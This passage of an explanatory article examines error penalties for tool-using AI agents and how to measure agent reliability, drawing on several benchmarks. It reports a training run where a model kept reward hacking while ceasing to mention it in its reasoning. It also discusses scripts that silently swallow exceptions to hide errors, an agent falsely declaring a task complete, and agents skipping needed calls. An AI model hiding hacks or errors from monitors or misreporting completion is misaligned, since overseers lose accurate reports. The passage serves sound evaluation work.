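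This result doesn't carry over directly to error penalties, because the two kinds of deduction encourage different behaviour. A fixed deduction per call is the same for an ambitious script as for a trivial one, so the agent has a reason to do more with each call. An error penalty discourages ambitious scripts, which are more likely to crash, and leaves trivial calls unpenalised. Cutting calls by two thirds can be a real improvement under a per-call deduction, but a similar fall under an error penalty might mean that the agent had stopped making the calls it found difficult, whether or not it needed them.

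### When only the visible sign disappears

An agent may also learn to hide the behaviour that the penalty is meant to prevent. The best evidence for this is only an analogy, because it concerns written reasoning rather than tool errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

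Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but the hacking did not decline. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

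The 61% is the fall in hacking vocabulary, not in the number of openly discussed hacks. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

A model that writes code can hide some of its tool errors, although they are harder to hide than intentions because the harness records them. It could wrap each script in code that catches every exception and prints nothing. If the agent in the census example had written the script with the commas that way, Python would have reported success and the five checks would have labelled the step as free of errors. The agent would have had neither a percentage nor the error message that told it what to fix.

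## Whether fewer errors make an agent more reliable

A script that hides its exceptions lowers an agent's error count without making the agent more reliable. Even when an agent really does make fewer tool errors, it becomes more reliable only if tool errors had caused much of its unreliability.

### What reliability includes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures between them:

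| Part | What it asks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with injected tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, each relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, and a score combining the two |
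| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of the violations |

None of the twelve is a count of tool errors, and an agent can do badly on most of them without making any. The measure of outcome consistency, for example, uses only results. If an agent attempts each of *T* tasks several times and succeeds on task *t* in a share *p̂*<sub>t</sub> of the attempts, its consistency is

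$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

An agent's consistency on a task can be scored as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. An agent that always solves three of five tasks and always fails the other two scores 1 on each task, while an agent that solves every task in three attempts out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Both succeed 60% of the time and could have the same error rate, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, whereas the second is equally likely to fail on any of them.

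Consistency is hard to interpret without a success rate. In *The Tool Decathlon*, which ran each model three times on 108 long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 51.9% at least once but only 20.4% all three times, which works out to a consistency of about 0.72. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher, at 0.93, because it failed nearly every task in all three runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks. When they injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, most models still succeeded almost as often as without the faults. The same models had low outcome consistency, so agents that cope well with failed calls can still give different results from one run to the next. The injected faults came from outside the agent, so the results are weaker evidence about mistakes that an agent makes itself.

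The most common safety violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund. A call that refunds the wrong amount can be well formed and run without failing, so a rule-based classifier would record no error.

### How errors go with success

Most models succeed less often in attempts with tool errors, and in *The Tool Decathlon* the drop was largest for GPT-5. The researchers suspect that wrong tool names lower success more than failed executions, which can be informative.

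The strength of the link between errors and failure depends partly on the harness. *The Tool Decathlon* uses a harness that, by default, ends an attempt when a model names a nonexistent tool or a call returns an error. The researchers modified it to pass the error to the model and continue. Without that change, an error would nearly always have meant failure, even for a model that could have recovered.

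Some failures involve no tool error. One model had to analyse the pop charts for each year of the 1940s. It finished 1940, advised the user to repeat the steps for the other nine years, and declared the task complete.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PruneTIR*, give a more detailed picture for one model, Qwen3-8B, solving problems from the 2024 AIME with Python:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
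|---|---|---|
| Failed calls, mean | 2.0 | 14.6 |
| Failed calls, median | 1 | 4 |
| Share of calls that failed, median | 25% | 100% |

The mean for wrong answers is far above the median, so a minority of attempts with very long runs of failures must account for much of the difference. When the model fixed a failed call, it usually took only a few turns.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the harness without changing the model. Once the model has fixed a failed call, the harness deletes the failures from the record. After three failures in a row, it discards them all and has the model write a new call from the point before they began. If that also ends in three failures, the model must continue without the tool for a while. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Getting the model out of failure loops evidently helps, though the restarts also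 give it extra chances to solve a problem.

Research agents also make errors that tool logs don't show. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 trajectories from three models, each running in two agent frameworks on the same 465 tasks. They divided every trajectory into spans, or stretches of work towards one local goal, and experts marked the spans that contained a harmful error. A harmful error is a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the route to the answer. Failed searches, tool noise and mistakes the agent recovered from don't by themselves count as harmful errors.

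At least one harmful error appeared in 97.3% of failed trajectories and 36.9% of successful ones. Given that 1,890 trajectories contained a harmful error, these shares imply that agents succeeded about 27% of the time when they made one and about 96% when they didn't.

The association is very strong, partly because of how errors are defined. The experts could see the correct answer, and a span that settles on a wrong answer counts as an error, so a failed trajectory will almost always contain one. The 36.9% figure is more informative. In more than a third of successful trajectories, the agent reached the right answer despite relying on something mistaken or unsupported. A similar mistake could lead to a wrong answer next time, so a success rate can overstate reliability too.

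Wang and colleagues also found that harmful errors were rare in retrieval (2.9% of spans) and common where the agent chose between candidates (60.5%) or wrote its final answer (51.8%). A research agent makes most of its search calls during retrieval. The error rate there is low partly because the study did not count failed searches, but a penalty on failed calls would not apply to the errors in the other two stages.

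### What difficulty does to these comparisons

Attempts with tool errors can succeed less often than attempts without them even if the errors do no harm. For example, an agent might make 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones, with a tool error in 10 of the easy attempts and 60 of the hard ones. It succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% on hard tasks, whether or not it has made an error.

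The 70 attempts with errors then include 9 successes on easy tasks and 18 on hard ones, a success rate of 39%. The 130 attempts without errors include 81 successes on easy tasks and 12 on hard ones, a rate of 72%. The 33-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

Comparing attempts by the same model at the same task would remove this problem, and any benchmark that repeats its tasks has the data to do this. The comparison still wouldn't show whether errors cause failure. That requires an experiment that adds or removes errors, like the one in ALFWorld.

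Comparisons between models have a different weakness, because models given the same tasks don't attempt the same amount of work. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 8.3 turns per task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 20.2. The researchers say Gemini 2.5 models sometimes gave up too early. A model that stops early has few chances to make an error, but Flash succeeded only 3.7% of the time. Stopping early may be one reason error frequency and success didn't correlate across models.

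The number of calls an agent makes doesn't measure a task's difficulty either. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email tasks, points out that this number is not the minimum the task required, and that the type of task and the available tools can both distort comparisons of call counts.

### Separating the explanations

To find out what training has changed, a researcher needs to know how often the agent calls its tool, on which problems, and how well it uses the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* separates these three factors. Its researchers trained two models to answer questions about detailed images, with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. The reward depended only on the answer. At 21 points during training, they ran every test question twice, once with the tool available and once without.

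The run without the tool sorts the questions into those the model can already answer and those it can't. Making the tool available can then help or harm in four ways:

| | Wrong without the tool | Right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the tool | Gain, if the answer becomes right | Harm, if the answer becomes wrong |
| The model doesn't call it | Gain, if the answer becomes right | Harm, if the answer becomes wrong |

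The lower row is possible because the tool's description is in the prompt and can affect the answer even if the model never calls the tool. The sum of the two gains minus the sum of the two harms is exactly the difference in accuracy between the two runs.

Each of the four is a product of three factors. For the gain from calls, it is

$$P(\text{wrong without tool}) \times P(\text{call} \mid \text{wrong without tool}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{call, wrong without tool})$$

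On questions a model gets wrong without the tool, the gain in accuracy depends on how many such questions there are, how often the model calls the tool on them, and how often those calls correct the answer. If a model gets 40% of questions wrong without the tool, calls it on half of those and corrects 30% of the ones it calls on, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 points. A model that called the tool on all of them and corrected 15% would also gain 6 points. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, although training should encourage the first to call the tool more often and teach the second to crop.

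The harm from tool calls can likewise fall either because the model stops calling tools on questions it can already answer, which may be sensible, or because its calls make fewer correct answers wrong.

In both models, tool calls spoiled fewer answers as training went on, and overall harm also fell. In Qwen3-VL, which had used the tool before, most of the fall came from calls becoming less harmful. In Qwen2.5-VL, which had not, it came mainly from the mere presence of the tool description doing less harm to answers.

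The gain from tool calls levelled off after an early rise in Qwen2.5-VL and declined throughout in Qwen3-VL. More than 70% of the change in performance was improvement that also appeared without the tool. A separate pair of models trained without any tool reached nearly the same tool-free accuracy, so this part of the improvement probably had little to do with learning to crop.

A declining gain could be misleading, since the problems a model still gets wrong become harder as it improves. The researchers therefore also tracked a fixed set of questions, those each model got wrong before training. The share of calls that led to a right answer on these questions rose substantially, but the set includes questions the model had since learned to answer without the tool. There was little improvement on questions it got wrong without the tool both before training and later. Training had made access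 to the tool less harmful, but had not made the tool much more useful on the hardest questions.

The researchers examined 370 of these persistent failures, which Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with the tool at the end of training. The model made no call in 271 of them. Two of the researchers read a random 100 of those and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. If the sample is typical, omitted calls account for about 220 of the 370 failures. In the 99 failures with a call, the model cropped the wrong area 52 times, cropped the right area but answered wrongly 37 times, and found a target that was still too hard to make out 10 times.

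A count of failed calls would leave out nearly all of this, since even a crop of the wrong area runs normally. The study used no error penalty, so it can't show what one would have done, but an agent that already omits so many useful calls has little to gain from another reason not to make them. It is easier to judge that a call was needed when the answer is already known to be wrong, so 82 may be somewhat high.

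### When success and wrong calls rise together

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent became more reliable while making more wrong calls. The benchmark disturbs 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways. Sixteen change what the model reads before it starts, for instance by adding typos to the request, a second tool with the same name, or a misleading note about a tool's cost. The other six are faults that occur while the tool runs, such as a timeout, a rate limit or an authentication failure. In those six, the agent's first call always fails, and the score depends on what the agent does next.

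They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks altered in the first sixteen ways and compared it with a public model trained by the same method on unaltered tasks. Neither model's training included running faults. On undisturbed tasks, the two models scored about the same, at 64.3% and 63.8%.

With running faults, failures fell from 808 to 702. Omitted calls fell from 47.0% of the failures to 34.2%, and wrong calls rose from 53.0% to 65.8%. Because the total also changed, the shares don't show whether wrong calls became more common or merely made up more of a smaller number. Converting them to counts settles it. Six faults on 199 tasks make 1,194 attempts:

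| After the first call failed | Trained on unaltered tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

A penalty that counted wrong calls would have ranked the second model below the first, although the second was better. The second model made 34 (8%) more wrong calls, but it also succeeded 106 more times and gave up 140 fewer times. Its error rate per call was lower, at 48% (462 of 954) compared with 53% (428 of 814).

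Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to greater persistence after a failure, which fits the counts. However, the benchmark gives full credit for retrying the right tool even after an authentication failure, when in practice the same call would probably fail again and it would be better to tell the user. In those cases, some replies that the benchmark counts as omitted calls, such as advising the user to try later, would be reasonable.

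Performance on undisturbed tasks was a poor guide to performance under faults. A model of the same size that learned by imitating examples scored 59.8% on undisturbed tasks, only 4 points below the public model. After a running fault, it scored about 2%, while the public model scored 32%.

These losses are much larger than those Rabanser and colleagues found, at least partly because the tests differ. In *AgentRobustBench*, the first call always fails and only the next turn is scored. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults at random into longer tasks, where an agent can try several ways around a problem. They also tested larger models.

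### Calling at the wrong times

Making more tool calls is no better a sign of reliability than making fewer errors. *ToolFailBench* has 750 tasks that need a tool, which showed how often models skip a necessary call, and 250 questions that need no tool. Soni used the 250 questions to count needless calls, and separately counted how often a model called the right tool but didn't use the result. The table shows four of the 19 models. "Clean use" means that the model called the tool and used what it returned.

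| Model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Ignored the result | Clean use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 98% | 30% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 78% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 0% | 2% | 79% |
| Grok-4.3 | 88% | 1% | 2% | 86% |

(The last two columns are shares of the tasks that needed a tool.)

Llama-3.1-70B called a tool about as often on questions that needed none as on those that needed one. Over all 1,000 tasks, it called a tool on about 76% and Qwen2.5-72B on about 61%. Qwen's rate was lower because it made no needless calls, and it made more of the necessary ones than Llama did. The overall call rate alone could make it look as if Qwen was avoiding its tools.

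When a model ignores a tool's result, the trajectory contains a valid call, a successful response and a wrong answer. This was most common in finance. By the rule-based labels, the median model among the 17 that rarely made needless calls ignored the result in about 12% of finance tasks, compared with less than 1% of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that a remembered share price competes with the one the tool returns. Each task is a single question and answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would notice such a mistake later in a longer task.

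### Measurements that tell improvement from avoidance

If a model makes fewer errors when trained with an error penalty than without one, the developer can use six measurements to find out why.

| Measurement | If the calls are better | If the agent is avoiding calls |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all tasks | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Call rate | Holds where the tool is needed | Falls where the tool is needed |
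| Errors per call | Fall for difficult calls too | Fall because difficult calls disappear |
| Success after an error | Holds or rises | Rests on too few errors to judge |
| Omitted calls on tasks that need the tool | Hold steady or fall | Rise |
| Success under unfamiliar faults | Holds or rises | Stays low, even if the faults themselves cost little |

Repeating each task several times would also show whether any gain in success is consistent. The example of the agent that kept reviewing an empty slide deck shows that no single row is enough.

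An agent can lower its errors per call by making trivial calls, so the rate needs a definition that makes this difficult. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, divides the number of outputs that match an error keyword by the number of calls. It describes the result as a lower bound because keywords miss semantic errors, but outputs that match a keyword without being errors could also make it too high. Reporting the rate separately for easy and difficult kinds of call would show whether an agent had improved its code or just made more easy calls.

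*LiveClawBench* measures how often an agent responds to an error by changing the arguments or switching tools instead of repeating the same call or giving up. This works for an invalid date but not for a timeout, after which *AgentRobustBench* gives full credit for repeating the call. *EmailBench* instead checks whether the next call runs. It excludes calls issued together in one turn, because the model wrote the later ones before it saw the first one fail. It also cautions that a successful next call doesn't prove that the agent learned from the error, and that some models had too few failures for a meaningful rate. Success on the whole task is the safer measure, because a trivial next call can run without repairing anything.

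Counting omitted calls requires tasks that clearly need a tool. *ToolFailBench* includes such tasks, and the crop-and-zoom study identifies them by testing the model without the tool. A developer who tests without the tool should settle the list of tasks before comparing the two trained models, or each will be measured on a different set.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks and have the same error rate, with one tool call in ten failing. Half the tasks need a tool. On those 50, either agent succeeds 80% of the time if it makes a call and 20% of the time if it guesses. Agent A makes a call on 40 of them, and agent B on 10. On the other 50 tasks, both agents succeed 90% of the time without making a call.

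The harness then makes every first call fail in a way neither agent has encountered before. Each agent recovers and succeeds on 40% of the tasks where it makes a call.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 40 | 10 |
| Failed calls | 4 | 1 |
| Errors per call | 10% | 10% |
| Omitted calls, out of 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Successes, normal conditions | 79 | 61 |
| Successes, every first call fails | 63 | 57 |
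| Successes under faults relative to normal | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Errors per call don't distinguish the two agents. B has fewer failed calls than A, but it also solves 18 fewer tasks, and its single failed call isn't enough to judge how well it recovers. The last row uses the formula that Rabanser and colleagues apply to tool faults. B scores better there too, because an agent that rarely uses its tools loses little when they break. A still solves more tasks under faults, 63 to B's 57.
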